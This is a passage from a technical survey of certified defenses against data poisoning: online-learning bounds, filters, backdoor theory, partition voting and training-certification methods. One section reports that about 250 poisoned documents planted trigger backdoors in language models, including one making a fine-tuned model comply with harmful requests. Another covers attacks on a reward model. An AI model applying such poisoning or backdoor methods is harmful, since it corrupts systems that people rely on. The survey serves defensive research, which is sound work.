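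Since c_i is never negative, the expected displacement stays below ν/(1 − ν) however long the attack lasts. This ratio equals the poisoned fraction ε, so the center moves by at most εr on average. The same limit holds for a sphere filter fitted once to a single class of data with the same ε, so the attacker gains nothing here from patience or observation. The center can move further in individual runs. With n = 1,000 and ν = 5%, the limit on the average is 0.053 radii, and the paper's variance bound allows a long-run standard deviation of about 0.024 radii.

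This result assumes that the detector accepts every clean point. In reality, a displaced sphere rejects some of the clean points that would have pulled it back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a monitor that restores a safe center and stops the updates if the false-alarm rate, the share of clean points rejected, exceeds α. The bound becomes

E(D_i) ≤ (1 − c_i) · (ν + α(1 − ν))/((1 − ν)(1 − α)),

where c_i now contains (1 − ν)(1 − α) in place of 1 − ν. In terms of ε, the ceiling is (ε + α)/(1 − α). At ν = 5% and α = 0.5%, it rises from 0.053 to 0.058. The theorem needs a limit on the attacker's share as well as the monitor, because the bound grows without limit as ν approaches 1, whatever the value of α.

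The formulas agreed well with tests on 2,950 real web requests and 20 types of exploit. The exploits lay between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the sphere, so an attacker would need to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic to get them accepted. For one exploit with a predicted threshold of 15.2%, a simulated attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%.

The proof also assumes that the mean of the clean data does not change. This assumption fits poorly with a detector that has limited memory so that it can follow changes in the data. If normal traffic drifts during an attack, the clean points no longer pull the center back to its original position.

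### Which filters permit rapid poisoning

Limiting how far the filter can move does not by itself limit the damage to a model trained on the data it accepts. In *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019) studied attacks on the model itself, with fixed filters set on clean data. Their learner uses the logistic loss, a smooth relative of the hinge loss, and takes one gradient step for each accepted point. The attacker knows the whole clean stream, can insert points anywhere in it, and wants the weights to end at a chosen target θ\*.

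Poisoning is rapid if the number of points the attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of the required precision. A filter resists poisoning if no number of points is enough for the attack to succeed.

Each step adds a positive multiple of yx to the weights, so the outcome depends on which vectors yx the filter accepts. If they all lie in a convex set that contains no point in the direction from the initial weights θ₀ to the target θ\*, no sequence of steps can reach θ\*. If the accepted vectors include arbitrarily short ones that point from the cleanly trained model to the target, poisoning is rapid. Between these cases, the attack may take one point or hundreds, or may be impossible.

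In the table, τ is the filter's threshold and β = μ₊ − μ₋ is the difference between the class means. All the filters also limit the length of x.

| Filter | Permits rapid poisoning if | Resists if |
|---|---|---|
| Length of x only | always | never |
| Trusted annotator supplies the labels | correctly labeled inputs include arbitrarily short yx in the target direction | all correctly labeled yx lie in a convex set that misses the target direction |
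| Sphere | τ is above the smaller of ‖μ₊‖ and ‖μ₋‖ | μ₊ and −μ₋ both point away from the target direction, and τ is at most the length of the shorter projection onto it |
| Slab | τ is above the smaller of \|⟨β, μ₊⟩\| and \|⟨β, μ₋⟩\| | the target has a lower weight along β than θ₀, and τ is at most ⟨β, μ₊⟩ and at most −⟨β, μ₋⟩ |

In the earlier example with class means at (2, 0) and (−2, 0), the sphere of radius 3 contains the origin, so it permits rapid poisoning. The slab with a threshold of 4 resists attempts to make the first weight negative. Because ⟨β, μ₊⟩ = 8 exceeds the threshold, every point the slab accepts, with either label, increases that weight, but the slab does not protect the second weight in this way.

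These conditions determine whether an attacker can reach a particular model. They do not limit the loss of the models that remain within reach.

In the experiments, attackers tried to reverse the clean model on four datasets using 80 to 200 points. The slab was in the resistant range even at thresholds that kept 70% to 80% of the clean examples. In a second set, the attacker supplied 10% of the stream at random positions without knowing future clean points, and the slab again did best on all four datasets. The lowest error rates mostly came from thresholds that kept 70% or 90% of the clean examples. This result depends heavily on the clean initialization data, because poison can rotate a slab fitted to a mixture of clean and poisoned data.

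The harm done by poisoned points also depends on how quickly clean points undo it. Wang and colleagues prove this with two tasks in which the filter accepts any input of length at most 1 and the attacker adds one point for every ten clean ones. In the first task, the only clean inputs are 1 and −1, and each clean point contains all the information the model needs. The attacker can cause errors on at most 10% of the clean points. In the second, each clean input is nonzero in only one of 10,000 features. With probability above 0.99, the attacker can then cause errors on at least half of the first million clean points. During 10,000 clean arrivals, each weight receives one clean update on average, of size at most 1, while 1,000 poisoned points can each shift every weight by up to 0.01.

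### Skipping extreme gradients

*Robust Online Convex Optimization in the Presence of Outliers* (van Erven, Sachs and colleagues, 2021) bounds the loss using a filter fitted to the stream itself. The learner is given an upper limit k on the number of outliers and keeps a list of the k + 1 longest gradients so far. It skips any point whose gradient is more than twice as long as the shortest one on the list. At least one gradient on a full list is clean, so the filter never passes a gradient longer than 2G, where G is the length of the longest clean gradient.

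For convex losses, the learner's total loss on the clean points then exceeds that of any fixed model by at most

2DG(√T + 2k + √k + 2),

where T is the number of rounds and D is the greatest distance between two permitted models. The bound holds for every sequence of points, so it covers an attacker who watches the model.

With 10,000 rounds and 300 outliers, the excess is at most 0.14DG per round. The term 2k contributes 0.12DG of this, and that contribution does not shrink on a longer stream if the attacker still supplies 3% of the data. Van Erven and colleagues prove that a term proportional to k is unavoidable. For the earlier illustrative value of ρR = 10, DG is 20 for the hinge loss and the guaranteed excess is 2.9. That guarantee is useless because an all-zero model achieves a loss of 1.

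### A ceiling on long-run loss

Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, instead compute a numerical bound for a particular learner and data distribution, as the static certificates do. Each arriving point z is poisoned with probability ν (they write ε). The attacker sees the model's entire history and can choose any poisoned point from a fixed set. This set corresponds to the feasible set F, because it can represent the points that an outlier detector admits.

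The learner updates its model from θ to θ′ using only θ and the new point. The sequence of models is therefore a Markov process, in which the future depends on the past only through the current state. The attacker wants to maximize the long-run average of a loss ℓ(θ).

Theorem 1 states that for any function λ of the model, this average is at most

C(λ) = max over θ and over poisoned points in F of E[λ(θ′)] − λ(θ) + ℓ(θ),

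where the expectation is over the next arrival, clean or poisoned. To see why, rearrange the definition for step t:

ℓ(θ_t) ≤ C(λ) + λ(θ_t) − E[λ(θ_{t+1})].

Summing these inequalities over T steps and taking expectations cancels all the λ terms except the first and the last. Dividing by T makes these two negligible if the expected value of λ stays bounded. The argument does not depend on the attacker's strategy.

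Bose and colleagues derive the theorem from weak duality. They write the attacker's problem as a linear program over long-run distributions of the model, with the constraint that one more step leaves the distribution unchanged. The function λ is the Lagrange multiplier for this constraint, and every choice of λ gives an upper bound, much as every model θ₀ gives a valid bound U(θ₀) against a static attacker. With λ = 0, the bound is just the highest loss of any permitted model. A useful λ must be high at models from which the attacker can do a lot of damage later, and simple enough that the maximum can be computed.

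### Quadratic test functions for mean estimation

To estimate a mean, the learner updates its estimate θ to θ′ = (1 − η)θ + ηz, where η is the learning rate, and the loss is the squared distance from the true mean. If λ is quadratic, the expression inside the maximum is also quadratic in θ and z.

Take one dimension, with clean data of mean 0 and variance 1, poison limited to the range −R to R, and λ(θ) = aθ². For a above 1/(η(2 − η)), the ceiling is

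C = (aη(1 − η)νR)²/(aη(2 − η) − 1) + aη²(νR² + 1 − ν).

With η = 0.01, ν = 3% and R = 10, the best choice is a ≈ 87, which gives a ceiling of 0.126. Poison always placed at R causes a long-run loss of 0.109, so no adaptive strategy can cause much more loss than this fixed one. A stricter filter with R = 5 lowers the ceiling to 0.038.

In higher dimensions, λ(θ) = θᵀAθ + bᵀθ, and finding the best matrix A and vector b is a convex problem. The theorem for this case assumes that the poison lies in a ball around the true mean, which amounts to an oracle sphere filter.

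For this task, Bose and colleagues tune a defense that adds Gaussian noise to every update. They report that it clearly outperformed training without a defense in simulations with 20 features. This is hard to reconcile with their threat model, in which the attacker sees the full history. Because the update is linear, the noisy model equals the noiseless model plus the accumulated noise. The attacker can therefore subtract the noise and use the best strategy against the noiseless learner, in which case the noise only adds to the expected squared error. The noise may hinder the particular attacker in a simulation, but it cannot lower the worst-case error.

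### Linear classifiers

The classifier trains on the hinge loss plus a penalty (σ/2)‖θ‖², one gradient step at a time. Writing z = yx for an input multiplied by its label, the update is

θ′ = (1 − ση)θ + ηz if ⟨θ, z⟩ ≤ 1, and θ′ = (1 − ση)θ otherwise.

All inputs have length at most 1, and this is the only restriction on the poison. Wang and colleagues proved that a filter that limits only length always permits rapid poisoning, but their learner had no penalty and their attacker could insert many points in a row. Here the penalty shrinks the weights at every step, so weights that start with length at most 1/σ stay within that limit. Clean points also keep arriving between the poisoned ones.

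Because the update contains an "if", a quadratic λ no longer makes the whole expression quadratic. Bose and colleagues compute one bound for when the poisoned point's margin is above 1 and another for when it is below 1, then take the higher. For each clean point, they replace the yes-or-no condition with a number between 0 and 1, and products of unknowns with linear limits. The resulting problem is convex, and its bound is still valid but may be loose, as with fractional word counts.

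The defender can then choose the learning rate η and the penalty σ by minimizing

clean loss + κ · ceiling,

averaged over related datasets, where κ sets the importance of robustness. For handwritten ones and sevens, for example, Bose and colleagues chose the settings using other pairs of digits, such as fours and nines. This avoids the need for clean data from the new task, but only to the extent that the tasks resemble each other.

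### Experiments on images and reward models

Bose and colleagues tested pairs of classes from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, with ν between 1% and 5%. They used a pretrained neural network to convert each image into features, then reduced these to 30 dimensions. The loss under the strongest of three standard attacks was always below the computed upper bound. No theorem guarantees that the gap between them closes, because the best λ may not be quadratic and the relaxations loosen the bound further.

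They also trained a reward model, which predicts how people would rate a language model's answers and can be used to train that language model. The ratings came from HelpSteer, an open dataset of answers scored on helpfulness, correctness and other qualities. The reward model was a linear model trained on features from BERT, a pretrained language model. BERT was kept frozen, so the attacker could influence only the linear model. For both helpfulness and correctness, settings with a high ceiling were vulnerable to the attacks, and those with a low ceiling were more robust.

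The hinge loss is an imperfect measure here. Bose and colleagues scale the ratings to run from −1 to 1 and multiply the features by them, so an answer with a rating at the midpoint becomes z = 0 and has a loss of 1 under every model. A low loss therefore does not imply accurate ratings, although it does imply a low error rate for a classifier.

The defenses in these experiments were regularization, the learning rate and, for mean estimation, noise. None of the experiments tuned the filter, which only set a fixed limit on the poison. Theorem 1 would allow other fixed filters, but each needs its own method for computing the maximum. A filter that changes during training, like Kloft and Laskov's detector, would have to be part of the state, and the set of feasible poison points would change with it.

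The upper bound also applies to the average loss over time. A model with a loss of 5 during 1% of the steps and zero otherwise has an average loss of only 0.05, but anyone who relies on it during those steps still faces a loss of 5.

### Attacks that never stop

A learner under constant attack may have bounded loss but never reach the best model. In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Hu and Duan (2026) study a learner that receives whole datasets, called tasks, one after another. It fits each new task while a penalty keeps the weights near their previous values. The attacker knows the current model and alters the data of some tasks.

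For some problems, no choice of penalties can guarantee convergence to the best model if the attacker poisons a constant share of the tasks and shifts the average of the data. The same holds for noise that averages to zero if its permitted variance grows at least in proportion to the number of tasks. Convergence is possible if the variance of such noise grows more slowly.

It is also possible if the attacker poisons only a fixed number of tasks, however severely, because the learner can then reject suspicious ones. Poisoned tasks are hard to identify because a large change in the weights may also come from a clean task that corrects earlier poison. Hu and Duan's test compares the last two updates in a way that cancels the influence of everything before them.

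## Why the bounds rarely carry over to deep networks

A deep network has several layers, each of which takes weighted sums of its inputs and then applies a nonlinear function, usually the ReLU, max(0, z). The loss is therefore no longer convex in the weights, but one part of the theory still holds. If the attacker must stay within a fixed feasible set, U(θ₀) is still an upper bound on the lowest training loss the network can reach, for any permitted weights θ₀.

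A ReLU network can reproduce any linear function, because z = max(0, z) − max(0, −z), provided it is wide enough and its weights can take the necessary values. The certificates for linear classifiers therefore also bound the network's lowest training loss, which on MNIST-1-7 under the oracle filter is below 0.1 at ε = 0.3. It is harder for the defender to draw conclusions about the network that training actually produces.

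### Training can miss the minimum

Steinhardt and colleagues warned that an attacker might steer a non-convex learner into a bad local minimum. This can happen even in a network with a single weight w, which gives each input x the score max(0, wx) − 1. In this example, 50 clean points are at x = 2 with the label +1, and another 50 are at x = 0 with the label −1. At w = 1, the network classifies all of them correctly, with zero hinge loss.

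The filter accepts any input between 0 and 20, and the attacker adds one point, so ε = 0.01. At w = 1, the worst point the filter accepts is x = 20 with label −1. Its loss is 20, so U(1) = 0.2. Whatever point the attacker adds, some weight has a training loss of at most 0.2.

Suppose the learner starts at w = 0.5 and takes a gradient step with step size 0.1 after each point. The clean points raise w to at most 1.1. The poisoned point has a gradient of 20, so it lowers w by 2, to −0.9 or below, wherever it comes in the order. The network then gives every input between 0 and 20 a score of −1. The gradient is now zero at every training point, so no later clean point can move w. The network misclassifies all 50 positive points, and its training loss is 1, five times the ceiling.

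A linear model would recover, because misclassified points would keep producing a gradient on its weight. Smaller steps or a limit on the gradient would also prevent this particular failure. But U does not depend on the step size or the order of the points, so the defender would need a separate argument about the training process.

### The worst feasible point is hard to find

For a linear classifier, a convex quadratic program finds the worst feasible point. A ReLU network's score has a great many linear pieces, and any of them might contain the worst point. Researchers who verify networks against altered test inputs face the same problem. Sosnin and colleagues explain that exact methods search all combinations of active and inactive units, which can be very slow, and that faster methods overestimate the range of possible outputs.

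If the defender searches by gradient steps and misses the worst point, the computed value of U is too low and is no longer an upper bound. Overestimating U keeps the bound valid but may make it useless. Suppose a network has five layers, and each can at most double the distance between two inputs. Moving a point 28 away from its class mean, about the radius that a sphere filter needs in 784 dimensions, can then change the score by up to 28 · 2⁵ = 896. At ε = 0.03 this adds about 27 to U, whereas a network that always outputs zero has a U of 1.03.

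The defender can avoid the problem by choosing a θ₀ that is easy to analyze, such as a linear function. This gives a valid upper bound on the lowest training loss, but a low training loss proves little for a flexible network.

### Near-zero training loss, whatever the test loss

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, point to experiments in which neural networks fitted randomly assigned labels. Take a network flexible enough to fit any labels on any set of distinct inputs, and suppose that a coin toss decides every clean label. No model can then have an error rate below 50% on fresh data. Yet some setting of the weights gives each clean input a score of +1 or −1 to match its label and keeps all other scores between −1 and 1. The clean loss is zero and no feasible point has a loss above 2, so

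U ≤ 2ε.

At ε = 0.03, the upper bound on the training loss is 0.06, although the true error rate is 50%. If the filter admits copies of clean points with reversed labels, an attacker who adds such copies forces a training loss of exactly 2ε. The upper and lower bounds then match, but their value is still unrelated to the test error.

Step (i), which replaces test loss with clean training loss, fails here. For linear classifiers, a theorem limits the gap between the two losses, and its main term depends on how well the permitted models can fit random signs. If a network can fit them perfectly, this term reaches its maximum. Many networks still do well on fresh data, but a bound that covers all permitted models at once cannot be used to prove this. The check a defender can run after training fails for the same reason. The defender uses it to infer a low clean training loss from a low total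 training loss, but a flexible network passes whether or not the poison has done any harm.

Step (ii) still holds, but step (iii) assumes that the filter deletes no important clean points, and this assumption may be less accurate for networks than for linear models. Manoj and Blum mention experiments that support a "long tail" theory, which says that a large share of real data consists of atypical examples that a network must memorize to do well. An outlier filter is likely to delete such examples.

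### Filters on learned features

Distance between raw pixels is a poor guide to what a photograph shows, so a defender may prefer to filter on the features the network has learned. Manoj and Blum describe one such method, spectral signatures. It estimates the mean and covariance of each class in feature space, then removes the points that lie furthest along the directions of high variance. Its inventors gave sufficient conditions for it to separate most outliers from most clean points, but those conditions depend partly on the poisoned points, which the attacker chooses.

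If a network learned its features from the poisoned data, a filter that uses those features is also fitted to that data. Poison can change fitted sphere and slab filters only by moving the class means, so a small semidefinite program can search for the worst effect. With learned features, the poison can change every feature throughout training, and F, the set of points the filter keeps, depends on the poison in a way that no comparable program captures.

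The network's flexibility also undermines filters that use losses or gradients. Once a network fits every training point, clean or poisoned, all the gradients are close to zero. Sever, which looks for directions in which gradients vary too much, then finds nothing to delete. Its theorem doesn't cover this case because it requires the average clean gradient to match the gradient of the expected loss at every permitted model.

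Like TRIM, iterative trimmed loss minimization keeps the points with the lowest loss and retrains on them. Manoj and Blum report that it worked against backdoors in its inventors' tests. But in experiments on simpler models, Diakonikolas and colleagues found that coordinated outliers often have a lower loss than the real data.

### When a backdoor can exist

Even without these gaps, a certificate for average error would give little protection against backdoors, because inputs with a trigger are rare in the clean distribution.

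Manoj and Blum give an exact condition for when a backdoor attack can succeed. In their framework, a trigger is a change to an input that preserves its true label. The attacker adds the trigger to examples of one class, labels them as the other class and puts them into the training set. The learner picks any classifier that makes no mistakes on the training data. The attack succeeds if that classifier mislabels nearly all inputs with the trigger, however many clean examples the learner has.

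Manoj and Blum prove that a successful backdoor attack exists exactly when a quantity called memorization capacity is at least one. This capacity is the largest number of separate sets of inputs on which a class of models can produce every combination of labels while agreeing with the true classifier on clean data with probability 1. Only sets that a permitted trigger can produce count.

If a linear spam filter's vocabulary includes a word that never appears in ordinary mail, the weight on that word has no effect on clean data, and an attacker can set it freely with poisoned examples. More generally, if the clean data have d features but lie in an s-dimensional subspace, and the trigger can shift an input in any direction, the capacity is at least d − s. By contrast, if the clean data cover all of a convex region and no input can lie outside it, the capacity of linear classifiers through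 the origin is zero, because any shift of the boundary would misclassify some clean data. The capacity never exceeds the VC dimension, so a more flexible class of models can leave an attacker more capacity to exploit.

Limiting a classifier's weights can reveal a backdoor. Suppose a linear classifier separates the clean classes by a margin γ and the trigger moves inputs by no more than γ. With enough clean and poisoned examples, no classifier within the corresponding weight limit can fit the whole training set with the required margin. This failure shows that the data are corrupt, though not which points are responsible. The test doesn't work for a network that can fit any training set, because it will fit the poisoned data too.

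### Why a small poisoned fraction offers no protection

In this framework, the number of poisoned examples that is enough for a successful attack is of order

(VC dimension + log(1/δ))/ε_adv,

where ε_adv is the share of triggered inputs on which the attack may fail, and δ is the probability that the whole attack fails. The number of clean examples does not appear. With enough clean data, the poisoned fraction can be as small as we like.

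Souly and colleagues, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found the same independence in language models, where 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every model size they tried. They trained 72 models with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents designed to teach a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens (the word fragments a language model reads) for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack did not succeed with 100 documents.

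A ceiling on average loss would barely reflect this attack. Even if the largest model had a loss of 20 on every poisoned token, which is more than it would get by guessing at random from a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, the average training loss would rise by only about 0.00003.

The theory does not explain the number 250. In the formula, the number of poisoned examples that suffices grows with the VC dimension, and so with the size of the network, but Souly and colleagues found that the number needed barely grew with network size. They tested only a few kinds of backdoor, and further training on clean data gradually weakened one that made the model switch from English to German. But when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, the absolute number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share.

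### Filtering and backdoor-robust learning

A defender could aim for low robust loss instead of low average loss. A model's robust loss is the share of inputs it misclassifies under at least one permitted trigger. Manoj and Blum prove that learning a model with low robust loss and filtering out backdoors are nearly equivalent problems.

Suppose poison makes up at most a third of the training set, and a filter keeps nearly all the clean examples and leaves a dataset on which some classifier has low robust loss. A learner that minimizes robust loss on this dataset then also has low robust loss on fresh data. For example, suppose a filter keeps 9,500 of 10,000 clean examples along with 500 poisoned ones, and the learner's classifier withstands every trigger on 95% of what remains. The classifier then fails on at most 500 of the remaining examples. Even if all of these are clean, and it also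 fails on the 500 clean examples that the filter removed, it withstands every trigger on 90% of the clean data.

The other direction starts from an algorithm that learns a robust classifier from poisoned data. The poisoned examples carry a trigger and a wrong label, so a classifier that ignores triggers tends to disagree with their labels, and the learner can use this disagreement to remove them. The theorem assumes that at most a sixth of the data is poisoned and that the algorithm tolerates twice the actual share of poison. Manoj and Blum attribute this factor of two to their method of proof.

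Both results assume that the learner knows the full set of possible triggers, that no trigger changes an input's true label, and that the robust loss class has a finite VC dimension. Neither result supplies a filter, and neither implies that a filter designed to limit average loss removes backdoors. Such a filter may leave enough triggered examples to make low robust loss impossible.

To use the equivalence in practice, the learner must also be able to minimize robust loss. Efficient algorithms can do this for linear classifiers with certain kinds of triggers. For networks, the usual substitute is adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to raise the loss. In Manoj and Blum's trials on MNIST, the robust training loss rose with the share of poisoned images, so a high value could serve as a warning. They left open how reliably this detects backdoors in deep learning.

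### What Sever's theorem gives a network

Diakonikolas and colleagues present Sever as suitable for neural networks. Their main theorem does not require a convex loss, but it guarantees only an approximate critical point, a model at which the expected loss is nearly flat. The one-weight network meets this standard after the attack because its expected loss on the clean data is completely flat at w = −0.9, yet it is wrong on every positive example.

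Sample size is another obstacle. The sufficient condition for the bounds requires about d/(σ²ε) training points, where d is the number of weights and σ² limits the variance of the clean gradients. With a million weights, σ = 1 and ε = 0.03, that is more than 33 million examples, ignoring constants and logarithms.

### Linear models on frozen features

The original bounds apply again if the defender freezes a pretrained network and trains only a linear classifier on its features, as in the Dogfish certificate. The loss is then convex in the trainable weights, and a quadratic program can find the worst feasible point in feature space. That point may not correspond to any real image, which can make the upper bound too high but never too low.

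The guarantee assumes that the attacker had no influence on the features. Suppose poisoned pretraining data caused the network to give every image with a certain trigger the features of a typical dog. A linear classifier trained on clean data will then label all such images as dogs, even though ε is zero. The certificate would not change, because the defender computes it from images without the trigger.

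Clean features are easier to obtain if the attacker can change only labels. Levine and Feizi describe an earlier defense by Rosenfeld and colleagues that learns features from the inputs alone, which this attacker cannot change, and then certifies a linear classifier on those features. If the attacker can also add or alter inputs, the defender needs a separate trusted dataset for pretraining.

### Two-layer networks without a filter

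Wang, Mianjy and Arora (2021), in *Robust Learning for Data Poisoning Attacks*, proved that ordinary stochastic gradient descent can withstand some poisoning on its own. They studied a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and trained only that layer's weights. The attacker changes existing examples instead of adding new ones. The proof assumes that, in the limit of infinite width, the features defined by the network's gradient at random initialization separate the clean classes with a margin γ.

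They cover three kinds of attack on n training examples:

- The attacker may move individual inputs by a fairly large amount, but the total movement can be at most of order γ²√n.
- The attacker may move every input, but each by no more than about 1/√(md), where m is the number of hidden units and d the number of input features.
- The attacker flips each label at random, with a probability that shrinks roughly like 1/√n.

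For 60,000 images, √n is about 245, or 0.4% of the data. That share shrinks as the dataset grows, so the first and third results cannot cover a constant poisoned fraction such as 3%.

With γ = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the first result also gives an upper limit of about 14 on the error rate, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. It requires more than 10 billion hidden units. Both figures leave out unspecified constant factors, but they are far from describing any practical network.

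The theorems require the network to be neither too narrow nor too wide. In experiments with convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues found that accuracy on poisoned data rose with width and then fell, but kept rising without poison. They did not prove that very wide networks must fail, and they noted that their theory does not easily extend to deeper networks.

### Voting over separate parts of the data

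Most certificates that work for deep networks today do not depend on training loss. In Levine and Feizi's method, a fixed rule assigns each training example to one of k groups, using only the example's content. The learner trains one network on each group, and the networks vote. Adding or deleting an example changes only one group, so it can change at most one vote. If 700 networks choose the winning class and 200 choose the runner-up, an attacker must change 250 votes to produce a tie. The prediction therefore withstands at least 249 insertions or deletions. Replacing an example counts as two changes.

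This guarantee holds for any test input, including one with a trigger. The vote is the same as it would have been without the poison, but it may still be wrong, because the unpoisoned networks could also have misclassified the input.

The networks can be of any size and architecture, but each one is trained on only a small part of the data. The guarantees were much weaker on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST because CIFAR-10 is harder to learn from few examples. On a set of German traffic signs with 43 classes, the method certified half of the test images against 20 insertions or deletions.

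This defense would require much smaller language models. Withstanding 250 added documents takes about 500 models, even if their vote is unanimous. Splitting the 260 billion tokens that Souly and colleagues used for their largest model would give each one about 520 million. That is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters by their rule of 20 tokens per parameter, whereas their largest model had 13 billion.

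If a learner needs q examples to make accurate predictions, a dataset of N examples can be split into about N/q groups, so partition voting tolerates at most about N/(2q) poisoned points. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, partition voting with the most data-efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defense.

A filter does not improve this certificate, because the guarantee depends on the number of poisoned points regardless of where they lie, and the attacker can keep them all inside F. A fixed filter does not weaken the certificate, since it keeps or removes each point independently of the others. A filter fitted to the whole dataset would invalidate the proof, because one poisoned point could change which clean points are kept in many groups. The defender can avoid this by fitting a separate filter within each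 group.

### Voting over random subsamples

The learner can also train each network on a random sample of the data. Suppose each sample consists of 100 draws, with replacement, from 60,000 examples, of which the attacker has replaced 100. The probability that a sample contains no poison is

(1 − 100/60,000)^100 ≈ 0.85.

The poison can therefore change the expected vote share of any class by at most about 15 percentage points, so a class that leads by more than 31 points keeps its lead. The learner has to estimate these shares from a limited number of trained networks, so the certificate holds only with high probability. Levine and Feizi report that their own certificates were larger than certificates of this type by Jia and colleagues for the median image on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. This bound also depends only on the number of poisoned points, so a filter would not strengthen it.

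### Interval bounds on training

Voting requires the learner to train many networks. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) instead certifies a single network by following its training step by step. For every weight, it keeps an interval that contains all the values the weight could have reached under any permitted attack. At each step, it bounds the possible gradients and widens the intervals accordingly. The final intervals bound the network's predictions, and hence its average error and the effect of targeted or backdoor attacks. The guarantee holds even if training doesn't reach a minimum or training loss differs from test loss, but it assumes that the starting point and the order of the data are fixed.

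If the attacker can replace examples with arbitrary ones, the learner must clip every component of each example's gradient to between −κ and κ. With n replaced examples in a batch of b and a learning rate of α, each step then widens every interval by at least

2αnκ/b.

With α = 0.02, κ = 0.1 and 60 replaced examples in each batch of 6,000, each weight's interval is at least 0.04 wide after 1,000 steps. In a layer where 1,000 inputs each have the value 1, the interval for the weighted sum is at least 40 wide. The intervals are computed as if the attacker could choose the worst poison for each weight separately, so the uncertainty grows quickly with width, depth and training time.

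The experiments therefore used small networks or trained only part of a larger one. For predicting household electricity use, a network with 50 hidden units had informative bounds even when the attacker could slightly alter all the training points. For retinal scans, the researchers trained only the final layer of a small convolutional network. Its certified accuracy stayed above its accuracy before fine-tuning until the attacker could mislabel about 600 of the 3,000 images of a new disease class in each batch.

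On MNIST, the method certified a classifier against flipped labels within seconds. Partition voting with 3,000 networks took about 20 hours but gave a stronger guarantee at every attack strength. For the test, the researchers assumed the images were clean and first reduced them to 32 features.

A fixed filter would not tighten the current bound for replaced examples, because that bound depends on κ and not on where the poison lies. The defender could try to compute the largest gradient that any point in F can produce and use it in place of κ wherever it is smaller. For a deep network, this again requires bounding a worst case over all feasible points.

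### Exact certificates

In 2026, Sosnin and colleagues published an exact method that avoids loose intervals by treating the whole training run as one mixed-integer program. They wrote it for ReLU networks of any depth but tested it only on single linear layers, with 80 to 320 training points. On a synthetic dataset of 100 points, the solver proved within an hour that it had found the worst attack for up to five flipped labels, but not for six or more.

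When the solver runs out of time, its current upper bound is still a valid certificate. In all of these tests, existing interval and relaxation methods could not certify accuracy above zero, partly because the datasets were so small.

The main barrier is the size of the program. It needs a binary variable for each ReLU unit, for every example in every training step. Training a network with 100 hidden ReLU units for one pass over 60,000 images would require six million variables.

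Of the network certificates described here, this one could use a filter most directly. The program already restricts replaced points to a chosen set, and that set could be the F of a fixed sphere or slab filter, since both have simple linear or quadratic formulas. The program could in principle include a fitted filter too, because each class mean is an average of training points and each deletion is a yes-or-no decision. The solver would then search for the worst attack on the filter and the model together, but the program would need even more variables.
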